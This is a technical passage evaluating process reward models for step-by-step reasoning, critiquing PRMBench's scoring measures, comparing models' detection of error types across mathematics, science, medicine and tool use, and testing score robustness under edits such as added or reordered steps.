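Pooling the error categories can raise the index even when a model barely detects errors within them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has an overall index of 6.5, but its index is between −0.8 and 1.5 in seven of the eight categories. It flags around 70% of steps in the two simplicity categories and very few elsewhere, and those two categories contain 27% of the negative steps but only 22% of the positive ones. Its overall index is higher because it flags more steps in categories where faulty steps are more common, even though it cannot find the faulty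 ones within them.

The index is also no better for ranking models. It ranks GPT-4o (41.1) above Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (38.8), while PRMScore reverses that order. The index weights positive and negative accuracy equally, although a one-point drop in positive accuracy produces over five times as many wrong verdicts as a one-point drop in negative accuracy. Whether equal weighting is appropriate depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

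### The similarity measure

Song and colleagues also report how similarly a model treats a correct solution and a faulty version of it. They define the similarity as

$$S = 100 - |\text{Acc}_{\text{pos}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{neg}}|,$$

where each accuracy is the share of correct verdicts within a whole solution, and average it over the dataset. "Positive" and "negative" refer here to solutions instead of steps. They interpret a similarity well above the random judge's 79.4 as a sign that a model has trouble telling positive steps from negative ones.

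This interpretation does not follow from the definition, because a perfect judge has 100% accuracy on both solutions and therefore a similarity of 100. The published numbers also don't fit the definition. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, another released PRM, accepts 96.1% of the positive steps in the redundancy category and has an overall accuracy of 83.5% there. If it also accepts about 96% of steps in the original solutions, its similarity should be about 87, but the published value is 99.0.

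That value makes sense if the measure compares the share of steps the model accepts in each solution, since this PRM accepts nearly every step in both. The two versions of the measure rank judges quite differently. These values are approximate and use PRMBench's average share of negative steps, except for the coin's, which is the published figure.

| Judge | Similarity of accuracies | Similarity of acceptance rates |
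|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 84 |
| Accepts every step | 84 | 100 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 79 | 79 |

If the measure does compare acceptance rates, a value close to 100 suggests that a PRM reacts very little to planted errors. But a perfect judge scores only about five points more than random guessing, so a value near 80 could come from a good PRM or a useless one. The expected score for random guessing also depends on solution length. It is 84.5 for two solutions of 13 steps and 79 for two solutions of seven steps, because shorter solutions produce larger chance differences. The accuracies on positive and negative steps show more clearly when a PRM is failing to react to errors.

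### Two results for one PRM

Skywork-PRM-7B has two very different PRMScores. The original results of Song and colleagues gave it 36.2, and their expanded results give it 65.1.

| Results | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | PRMScore | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.1 | 79.7 | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| Expanded | 88.5 | 42.7 | 65.1 | 31.2 |

The smaller Skywork-PRM-1.5B's score also changed, from 31.7 to 61.1, but the scores of the other original PRMs moved by at most 0.1. This suggests that the Skywork models were run differently, not that the labels or formula changed. The cause could be a different threshold or a correction to how the evaluation code reads Skywork's outputs.

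PRMBench's online leaderboard still lists the old score of 36.2 for Skywork-PRM-7B, as does the table that Song and colleagues use to discuss bias. In their detailed category results, the model has new scores for redundancy, contradictions, domain inconsistency and overconfidence, but its scores for circular reasoning, counterfactual steps, missing conditions and traps are the same as in the original results.

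The four old scores don't belong with the new total. In those categories, the PRM accepts between 25% and 31% of positive steps. Even if it accepted every step of the correct alternative solutions, its positive accuracy over the whole benchmark would be about 63%, not 88.5%.

The choice between the two scores affects several conclusions. Skywork-PRM-7B is among the weakest PRMs with a score of 36.2, but fourth of 14 with 65.1. It was also the main example of a PRM biased towards flagging steps, but in the expanded results it accepts most of them. PRMBench's developers announced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the new best open-source PRM when they added it in January 2025. Its score of 65.5 was then five points ahead of the next best, but the new Skywork score reduces that lead to 0.4.

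### Averages over unlike categories

Multi-solution consistency contains only correct solutions, so negative F1 is meaningless there. Published scores reach 100, so Song and colleagues must leave out the negative half for this category. If they use only the positive F1, precision is always perfect and a model that accepts a share $r$ of steps scores $2r/(1+r)$, which means that deciding by a fair coin flip would score 66.7 out of 100.

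Scores on the correct solutions raise the sensitivity average even for the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Its sensitivity average is 77.0, above its 73.9 for soundness, but drops to about 65.8 when the correct solutions are excluded.

The distortion can be large. For example, a model that accepts every step would score about 44 for simplicity, 46 for soundness and 63 for sensitivity, based on each category's average numbers of steps and faulty steps. The overall PRMScore is much less distorted because it pools steps and correct alternative solutions make up under 3% of the cases.

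Scores from different error categories aren't fully comparable, because the share of negative steps ranges from 11% for contradictions to 27% for circular reasoning. Suppose a PRM accepts 90% of positive steps and flags 40% of negative ones in both categories. Its PRMScore would be about 63.8 for contradictions and 66.4 for circular reasoning. A gap of two or three points between categories can therefore come solely from their different shares of negative steps.

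### Several scores called F1

Song and colleagues say that PRMScore follows Zheng and colleagues, but the F1 in Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, judging each solution as a whole. DeltaBench's F1 is close to a negative F1, and Hard2Verify's F1 combines accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on incorrect steps.

ReasonEval-7B's results on PRMBench would look very different under each of these conventions.

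| Measure | ReasonEval-7B |
|---|---|
| F1 on positive steps | 90.8 |
| PRMScore | 60.0 |
| Harmonic mean of positive and negative accuracy | 34.7 |
| Negative F1 | 29.2 |

All four are computed from the same verdicts. If a paper reports "F1 on PRMBench" without a formula, readers have to guess which one it means. A PRMScore can't be meaningfully compared with a ProcessBench F1, even for the same PRM.

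### What to publish with a score

An evaluator helps readers most by publishing the four counts, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, for each category. Readers can then calculate any of these measures, combine categories and check the totals.

Even the published percentages allow one such check. Overall accuracy is an average of positive and negative accuracy, weighted by the shares of the two kinds of step, so the share of negative steps must be

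$$n = \frac{A_+ - \text{Acc}}{A_+ - A_-}.$$

For ReasonEval-7B this gives 15.7%, as expected. For QwQ, used as a critic, it gives 18.6%, which suggests that QwQ's score covers a different set of steps. One likely reason is that the evaluation left out QwQ's unusable outputs. The different mix of steps raises its PRMScore by only about half a point. The larger worry is that a critic may fail to return complete lists mainly for long or difficult solutions, and leaving those out would make it look better than it is. An evaluator should report how many outputs were unusable and how the score treats them.

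Evaluators should choose thresholds on data that the final score doesn't use. They can set aside some of the source problems, choose the threshold on the solutions to those problems, and apply it unchanged to the rest. All versions of a problem should stay on the same side of the split, since PRMBench's error categories reuse the same solutions. The threshold should also be the same for every error type, because someone using a PRM doesn't know in advance which type of error a step contains. Evaluators should also report exactly how they handle ties.

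The right criterion for choosing the threshold depends on the purpose. Maximising PRMScore is reasonable for a general comparison. For training, where false alarms may discourage good reasoning, it might be better to fix the share of positive steps that each PRM may flag and compare how many negative steps each one catches. This comparison is already possible for three of the released PRMs, which accept almost the same share of positive steps.

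| PRM | Positive steps accepted | Negative steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |

At about the same false-alarm rate, the Qwen PRM catches more than twice as many negative steps as the RLHFlow one.

An evaluator can also avoid thresholds by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive step scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gets 50%. On the cosine solution, Math-Shepherd gets 83% and ReasonEval-7B gets 56%. Math-Shepherd therefore ordered the steps fairly well, which its 50.0% accuracy at the usual threshold doesn't show. Evaluators still need verdicts, because a PRM that orders steps well can fail in a system that rejects every step scored below a badly chosen threshold.

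Scores should be reported with their sample sizes. To save money, Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases, or about 48 for each error type. o1-mini's overall score of 68.8 ties with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was tested on all 6,216 cases. With 48 solutions, a detection rate near 50% for the first faulty step has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so most differences between o1-mini and the other critics on a single error type are too small to interpret.

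## Reading the results: which errors reward models miss

In 2025, Song and colleagues used PRMBench to test 14 released PRMs and 11 language models prompted as critics. The critics Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini shared the highest PRMScore, 68.8, although o1-mini judged only a 394-case subset. The best open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. That 0.6-point gap is too small to support Song and colleagues' conclusion that even specially trained PRMs lag behind the leading general models, and the Qwen PRM beat GPT-4o, which scored 66.8.

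All 25 models are old by late-2026 standards, so their total scores are a poor guide to a current model's score. The results by error type remain more useful because some of the weaknesses come from the labels PRMs are trained on.

### Detection by error type

Models with similar totals can miss very different errors. This table shows how many negative steps of each type two models flag, and how many positive steps in the same solutions they wrongly flag.

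| Error type | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, negative accuracy | Its false alarms | GPT-4o, negative accuracy | Its false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 5.4% | 2.6% | 70.4% | 33.5% |
| Circular reasoning | 22.8% | 5.7% | 66.2% | 34.6% |
| Missing condition | 24.1% | 6.2% | 34.7% | 11.2% |
| Trap | 44.3% | 6.1% | 39.3% | 9.5% |
| Counterfactual step | 50.6% | 6.8% | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| Contradiction | 54.5% | 8.4% | 74.3% | 15.7% |
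| Domain inconsistency | 58.7% | 9.9% | 80.4% | 18.7% |
| Overconfident error | 64.1% | 5.7% | 56.5% | 9.6% |

GPT-4o flags more of the negative steps in six of the eight categories, but it also raises more false alarms in all eight. It flags 70.4% of redundant steps, but about three-quarters of the steps it flags in that category have positive labels. Some of those flags may be correct, because the original solutions contained unnecessary steps that PRMBench labels positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking flags fewer redundant steps (47.1%) but only 9.1% of the positive ones, which is a better balance for most purposes.

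The results give little sign that GPT-4o has an advantage in recognising the errors, even though it also wrote them. On domain inconsistency, GPT-4o's best category, Gemini 2.0 Flash flags 87.5% of the negative steps, though with more false alarms, and DeepSeek-R1 flags 84.1% on the smaller subset.

### Why redundant steps pass

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores redundant steps almost the same as positive ones, and its training labels are a likely reason. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step as neutral if it restates something known, and they counted neutral steps as positive. Monte Carlo labelling also gives redundant steps high labels. If a step repeats a correct multiplication, the continuations can still reach the right answer, so the step's label stays high.

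A PRM that learned either kind of label perfectly would accept redundant steps. It might even score them higher than new steps, because repeating a calculation is less likely to introduce a mistake than doing a new one. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, another released PRM, accepts 97.6% of the redundant steps but only 92.3% of the positive ones.

Song and colleagues also point to the neutral label and suggest training on fewer neutral steps, but they did not test this. A controlled test would train the same model twice on the same solutions, changing only the labels of the redundant steps. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from comparing released models.

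ReasonEval-7B has a separate score for redundancy. It flags 25.1% of redundant steps and 6.0% of positive ones, the widest gap of any PRM in the test, although it is far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Greater model size hardly helps detect redundancy. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRMs, the share of redundant steps flagged rises only from 3.5% to 5.4%, while the share flagged rises from 37.6% to 54.5% for contradictions and from 39.1% to 58.7% for domain errors. Both comparisons fit the explanation that the labels are the problem, but they don't prove it, because ReasonEval differs from the Qwen models in more than its labels.

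The same explanation may cover part of the weakness on circular reasoning. In PRMBench's published example, every equation is true and the answer is correct, so continuations from the circular steps would usually succeed. A human labeller judging validity could still reject those steps, so labels are a weaker explanation here.

### Missing conditions

Both kinds of model usually fail to flag steps with missing conditions. GPT-4o flags 34.7% of these steps, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 28.0% and the Qwen PRM 24.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash flags the most of the four proprietary critics, 45.7%, but it also wrongly flags nearly a fifth of the positive steps.

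The models appear to miss the step where a condition is first omitted about as often as they miss the faulty steps overall. Song and colleagues report what appears to be the detection rate for the first faulty step in each solution. For missing conditions, it is 24.9% for the Qwen PRM and 33.3% for GPT-4o, almost the same as their rates for all faulty steps. PRMBench's awkward labelling of steps that inherit an error therefore does not seem to explain the low rates. It could have done so if the models had caught the original omission and missed only the later steps that depend on it.

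Bad labels are also unlikely to be the only cause. The volunteer who judged this category got a PRMScore of 81.6, close to the human scores for other error types, while the best model got 63.3. This 18-point gap is the largest in any category, slightly larger than the gap for circular reasoning. The human score comes from one person's verdicts on 50 cases, but a person can evidently find most of these errors.

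A more natural explanation is that the fault is something the solution omits. A model can detect a contradiction by comparing two lines of the solution, but detecting a missing condition requires working out when a rule applies and finding that the solution never checked it. This explanation is plausible but untested. An evaluator could test it by stating the condition explicitly in the problem, leaving the faulty solution unchanged, and measuring whether detection improves.

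### The bias towards accepting steps

Song and colleagues report that PRMs often favour positive verdicts. Their clearest case is RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which accepts 95.0% of positive steps but flags only 13.0% of negative ones. It flags about 6% of all steps, although nearly 16% are faulty. It detects redundant steps least often (1.2%) and overconfident errors most often (33.5%).

Some PRMs are biased toward accepting steps, but not all. Based on the published accuracies, seven of the 14 PRMs flag fewer steps than are faulty, and the other seven flag more. On average, the PRMs accept 82.4% of positive steps and flag 35.5% of negative ones, which works out to flagging about 20% of all steps. The best PRMs are among those that flag too few, so the bias matters more in practice than the even split suggests. The larger Qwen PRM flags about 11% of steps.

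Training as a reward model can't be the only cause of leniency, because some critic models are just as lenient. R1-Distill-Llama3.1-70B, an open reasoning model, accepts 97.4% of positive steps but flags only 15.2% of negative ones.

It is unclear how much of this leniency a different threshold would remove, because one pair of accuracies per PRM can't show how well the PRM ranks the steps.

### Where the error comes in the solution

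Some PRMs detect errors better at later steps. Song and colleagues plotted the share of faulty steps that models flagged against step position. Detection rates stayed fairly level for the proprietary critics but rose gradually for PRMs including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B.

The plot covers only faulty steps. A PRM that gave lower scores to all steps towards the end of a solution, correct or faulty, would produce the same curve without getting any better at finding errors. Plotting false alarms by position would show whether this is happening. In the cosine solution, both of these PRMs give low scores to the last step, which is labelled positive, but one example isn't enough to establish a pattern.

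Position is also confounded with error type. One can rank the seven types other than redundancy by how late their first faulty step comes on average, and again by how often a model detects them. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, is shown below.

| Model | Rank correlation between lateness and detection |
|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.82 |
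| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 |

Overconfident errors, for instance, come latest and are the Qwen PRM's best category, while circular steps come earliest and are among its worst. With only seven error types, these correlations between position and accuracy are rough, but they fit the finding that position affects PRMs more than it affects critics. Late errors may be easier for PRMs to detect, which would raise scores on the types that come late, or those types may be easier to detect wherever they occur. Comparing early and late errors of the same type would distinguish these explanations, and PRMBench has enough cases to do it.

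Song and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples in the critics' prompts, which had little effect on overall scores. Scores on individual error types could still have changed more, with gains on some offsetting losses on others.

### Planted errors in science problems

PRMBench-STEM, the companion set, has 2,342 cases in biology, 1,543 in chemistry and 1,619 in physics. PRMs do worse on it than on mathematics on average, as Song and colleagues report, but the gap is only about two points for the 13 PRMs tested on both mathematics and biology. The best PRM does better in all three sciences than in mathematics. These are the PRMScores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

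| Error type | Mathematics | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.4 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 44.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 50.6 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Missing condition | 60.3 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| Trap | 71.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| Counterfactual step | 73.7 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Contradiction | 71.1 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Domain inconsistency | 72.2 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 |
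| Overconfident error | 78.6 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Overall | 68.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |

Scores from the mathematics and science sets aren't directly comparable, because about 37% of the steps in the science solutions are faulty, compared with 16% in mathematics. This difference alone lowers the score of a lenient PRM. If RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B kept the same accuracies, its PRMScore would drop from 54.2 in mathematics to about 49 in science. It scored 47.0 in biology, so most of its apparent decline could come from the higher share of faulty steps.

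The weakness on redundancy also appears in biology, where five PRMs, including both Qwen models, have redundancy scores between 42.8 and 43.0. Scores this close suggest that all five accept nearly every step, which would produce that result if about a quarter of the steps were redundant. ReasonEval-7B, which outputs a separate score for redundancy, gets 74.5 in biology, 69.4 in chemistry and 71.5 in physics. It leads the PRMs in every subject, and the larger ReasonEval-34B comes second each time. This is further evidence that most PRMs miss redundancy because they weren't trained to report it.

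The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, doesn't show the same weakness on missing conditions in science as in mathematics. If its accuracies were the same as in mathematics, it would score about 57 on this type at the science set's average share of faulty steps. It actually scores 73 to 76, so it must be catching far more of these errors. The science solutions are only about half as long and may be easier, or GPT-4o may have planted more obvious omissions in them. Either way, the difficulty of missing conditions depends on the problems and on how the errors were written. Weaker PRMs still do badly, and the average score for this type is between 52 and 55 in each science.

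The results for critics are less informative because Song and colleagues tested no proprietary models on the science problems. The open critics scored well below the best PRM, with a top score of 54.5 in biology.

### Natural errors in science and logic

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much bleaker results in *LSR-BEN*, which tests PRMs on errors that models made on their own. The benchmark contains 3,595 solutions by 15 language models, about half of them flawed. The problems cover biology, physics, chemistry, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and recorded its type. When they disagreed, they saw one another's reasons and could revise their verdicts. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions overall.

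The task and F1 score are the same as in ProcessBench, so scores in mathematics are easier to compare with scores in other subjects than they are with PRMBench-STEM. VersaPRM, the second model in the table, is an 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on several subjects. The last three models are language models prompted as critics and allowed to reason before answering. The science column is an average over four subdomains, and the logic column is an average over five.

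| Model | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 59.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 65.1 | 63.8 |

The Qwen PRM nearly matches the critics in mathematics but falls far behind them in other subjects. In biology, it accepts 94.2% of flawless solutions but finds the first error in only 20.4% of flawed ones. Biology is also the subject where it scored highest on PRMBench-STEM, which uses planted errors, so someone who saw only those results would have concluded that this PRM transfers well to science.

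Longer solutions probably explain some of the drop from ProcessBench, since solutions average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench. But the critics' scores fell only about half as much on the same solutions. Training on mathematics alone is the most likely reason for the rest of the drop. VersaPRM, which had broader training, scores only 17 points lower on LSR-Ben as a whole than on mathematics, compared with 41 points lower for the Qwen PRM. It also beats every other PRM at abductive reasoning (finding the cause that explains an observation), scoring 40.0 to the Qwen PRM's 8.5. However, VersaPRM does worse than the Qwen PRM in physics, chemistry and computer science.

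Leniency towards errors also depends on the subject. On inductive problems, which require inferring a rule from examples, the Qwen PRM accepts only 30.5% of flawless solutions.

Sun and colleagues also break down the results by error type. An error counts as missed if the model accepted every step up to and including the first faulty one. A step has a knowledge error if it relies on incorrect outside information, and a factual error if it contradicts something stated in the problem.

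| Error type | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, missed | GPT-5.5, missed | Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72.5% | 15.5% | 32.9% |
| Factual | 48.2% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Computational | 52.7% | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| Logical | 56.4% | 16.5% | 22.8% |

These rates are for the critics without extended reasoning. Of these error types, all four PRMs in this analysis, including VersaPRM, missed knowledge errors most often. This resembles the pattern for missing conditions in PRMBench's mathematics problems, since in both cases the text of the solution isn't enough to reveal the error. However, error type is partly a proxy for subject, since knowledge errors make up 43.5% of the errors in biology and none in four of the five logic sets.

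Sun and colleagues conclude that language models perform worst on computational errors. This is true of their four critics on average, but not of every critic. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2 missed many of these errors, while DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 18.9%, its lowest miss rate for any error type.

Sun and colleagues' other main conclusion is that critics flag errors too readily and PRMs overlook them. The claim about PRMs is well supported. The claim about critics relies partly on how often a model names a step before the true error, which GPT-5.5 did in 41.7% of flawed solutions. But the published prompt describes the steps as numbered from 0, while its tags start at 1. A critic that followed the description would give a number one too low, so Sun and colleagues would count a correct answer as a premature flag.

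Results on flawless solutions avoid this problem, because the correct answer there is −1 under either numbering. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 accepts an average of 69% of these solutions across the nine subdomains. The Qwen PRM accepts 82%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts 87%. Only some critics are therefore overzealous in flagging errors, and the strongest one tested is not among them.

LSR-Ben can't show whether redundancy is a problem in these subjects, because a first-error test doesn't label steps that are true but useless.

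### Medicine and tool use

A PRM trained outside mathematics can have the opposite bias. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies PRMBench's approach and PRMScore to medical reasoning. Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, a released medical PRM, flags 83.8% of the faulty steps but also many correct ones, and scores only 56.1. The highest-scoring critics are GPT-5.4 at 75.4, GPT-5.2 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.7, about 20 points above the average open critic.

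Tool use requires a different kind of test, because each step is an action with consequences, such as a call to a search service. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds its test cases from four existing tool-use benchmarks. Each case contains the interaction history, the available tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Some cases isolate a single mistake, while others come from complete runs in which an agent failed over several steps. Several language models checked the labels.

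Asking a PRM to prefer one of two actions avoids having to choose a threshold, and random scoring would succeed half the time. It also hides leniency. A PRM that scored the correct action 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90 would pass, even though a system that blocked only actions scoring below 0.5 would let both through. Li and colleagues report clear differences between models and see promise in PRMs specialised for tool use. This supports training in the target domain. However, the pairs don't correspond to simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so they can't confirm PRMBench's pattern by error type.

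### Where scores stand in 2026

The most detailed new PRMBench results are in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which further trains Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its scores for the original model are within 0.1 of Song and colleagues' for every error type, which suggests that the published breakdown is reproducible. Training on 12,000 pairs of solutions raised the overall score from 65.5 to as much as 67.2.

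The next table compares this result with the leading scores from 2025. Its sensitivity column averages the scores for missing conditions and traps, and excludes those for correct alternative solutions because they raise every model's official average.

| Judge | Overall | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity, faulty solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 83.8 | 81.0 | 84.3 | 81.9 |
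| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 63.0 |
| o1-mini (394 cases) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, retrained in 2026 | 67.2 | 55.8 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, original | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 63.4 |

The retrained PRM scores almost as high as one ten times its size. It improves most on circular reasoning, from 55.0 to 60.2, followed by missing conditions, from 57.7 to 60.4. Its redundancy score rises only from 49.1 to 51.4, and its score on overconfident errors falls from 78.5 to 76.4. Its simplicity score is still more than 10 points below the best critic's.

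Other 2026 work reports lower overall scores from smaller models. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, trained 4-billion-parameter PRMs on the same solutions with different labels. The PRMScore was 38.8 with Monte Carlo labels, 58.8 with new labels that measure how far a step shifts a model towards the right answer, and 60.7 with a mixture of the two. In principle, the new labels should help with redundancy, since repeating a calculation shifts the model very little towards the answer.

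The 20-point gain probably overstates how much the PRM's judgement improved. A PRM that accepted every step would score 45.7, so a score of 38.8 suggests a badly placed threshold. In the same comparison, the area under the ROC curve hardly differs, at 0.759 for the Monte Carlo labels and 0.765 for the new ones.

A limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no PRMBench score for a current frontier model, though one may exist. Without one, 68.8 is only the highest score among models from 2025 and earlier, not a measure of the state of the art. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5.4's score of 75.4 on MedPRMBench, which uses the same scoring formula on different problems, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on LSR-Ben, which doesn't test for redundancy. Neither result shows whether newer critics are better at detecting circular reasoning and missing conditions, the two kinds of error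 on which earlier critics were furthest behind people.

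## Checking the scores under controlled changes to a solution

Testing a PRM on labelled errors shows which ones it misses but rarely why, because error types also differ in position, length and wording. To narrow down the cause, an evaluator can score a solution, change one property, score it again, and check whether the score moved as it should.

Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as checking relations between a program's outputs when the correct output is unknown or impractical to obtain. For example, a step's score should stay about the same if "compute the sum" becomes "add the numbers", even though nobody can say what the right score is.

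The expected response depends on what the score is meant to measure. *SANE* (2026), which covers tests for language models used as judges, gives the example of adding relevant detail to an answer. This should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if the detail was missing before. For a PRM that scores validity, the expectations are roughly these:

| Change | Effect on the reasoning | Expected score |
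|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | none | same |
| Swap two independent steps | none | same |
| Restate an earlier result | still valid, but longer | same |
| Add a check that succeeds | still valid, with more support | same or higher |
| Insert a false assumption | no longer sound | lower |
| Change the numbers in the question | solution no longer fits the question | lower |

An evaluator needs to test both harmless and harmful changes, because a PRM that gave every step 0.7 would pass every test in which the score should stay the same.

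### Added steps, reordered steps and confident phrases

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested three changes to a solution that should not affect its score. The example solution calculates $a = 2 \cdot 3 = 6$, then $b = 5 - 1 = 4$, then $a + b = 10$. One altered version adds remarks such as "To summarise: both a and b are computed". Another calculates $b$ before $a$. The third puts "Clearly" or "By definition" in front of the steps.

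The test used 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. Llama 3 70B generated the solutions, and Shihab and colleagues had the model insert an error into half of them to ensure there were enough flawed ones. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. Each PRM's score for a solution was the mean of its step scores.

They measured the correlation between score and correctness, which drops if a change makes the scores less informative. They also measured the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value, for example from 0.50 to 0.56. The critic in the last row is Llama 3 8B, prompted to judge whole solutions.

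| Model | Correlation, original | With added steps | Reordered | With confident phrases | Score up over 10%, added steps | Score up over 10%, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.370 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 0.392 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 0.385 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
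| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B critic | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.334 | – | – |

Added steps hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs most, while reordering hurts Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. The Qwen PRM has the highest correlation on unaltered solutions but also the highest rate of inflated scores, so a good result on ordinary solutions does not guarantee robustness. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust mainly because its scores had little relation to correctness even before the solutions were altered. The critic's small drops are hard to compare with the other models' drops because it gave each solution a single verdict of 0 or 1 and had no step scores to average.

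A score can't exceed 1, so a solution that starts above 0.91 can't rise by 10%. If the Qwen PRM gives most correct solutions an average score above 0.91, then most of the 47.6% are flawed solutions, whose scores it is most important not to raise.

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as random noise. Noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ that is unrelated to correctness would reduce a correlation $\rho$ to

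$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the original scores. For Math-Shepherd's drop from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the scores themselves. Their own plot suggests a different explanation. After reordering, the scores of flawed solutions drift upwards while those of correct solutions stay roughly where they were, so the change does depend on correctness. Some of the reordered versions also moved the step that the PRM had scored highest, which makes them a harsher test than a random swap.

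Confident phrases had very little effect. No correlation fell by more than 0.02, although Shihab and colleagues warn in their abstract that such phrases distort the scores. PRMBench's category of overconfident errors lacks this comparison. The result suggests that when a PRM misses an overconfident error, the tone is seldom the reason. However, a single "clearly" is milder than some of PRMBench's examples, which use a whole step to insist that an earlier calculation was wrong.

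### How added steps change a combined score

Part of the damage from added steps comes from the averaging, which also rewarded padding in the *ScalePRM* training runs. If a solution has $k$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the overall mean changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right).$$

The change is larger for short solutions, which fits Shihab and colleagues' finding that added steps hurt the Qwen PRM more on GSM8K, where solutions are shorter. The formula assumes that the original steps keep their scores, but an added step can change the scores of later steps.

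In an invented example, a sound solution has four steps that score 0.80 each, and a flawed one has four steps that score 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.85. Either solution could also include four harmless restatements that score 0.95 each.

| Solution | Product | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flawed | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sound, with four restatements | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
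| Flawed, with four restatements | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Without restatements, the mean, product and minimum all rank the sound solution higher. Adding restatements only to the flawed solution gives it the higher mean, 0.87 against 0.80. Adding them only to the sound solution gives the flawed one the higher product, 0.34 against 0.33. The minimum ranks the sound solution higher in every case, but only because every restatement scored well. A single restatement scoring 0.45 would drop the sound solution's minimum below the flawed one's. If each restatement had a 5% chance of scoring that low, adding four to the sound solution would reverse the ranking about 19% of the time.

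*StrictPRMBench* (2026) measures such reversals with real PRMs, rescoring each edited solution before comparing it with the others. It tests both the product and the geometric mean, which is the $k$th root of the product and so removes the automatic penalty for length. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the edits changed the winning solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean. But the geometric mean can still favor a flawed solution. In the invented example, it would give the padded flawed solution 0.85 and the unpadded sound one 0.80.

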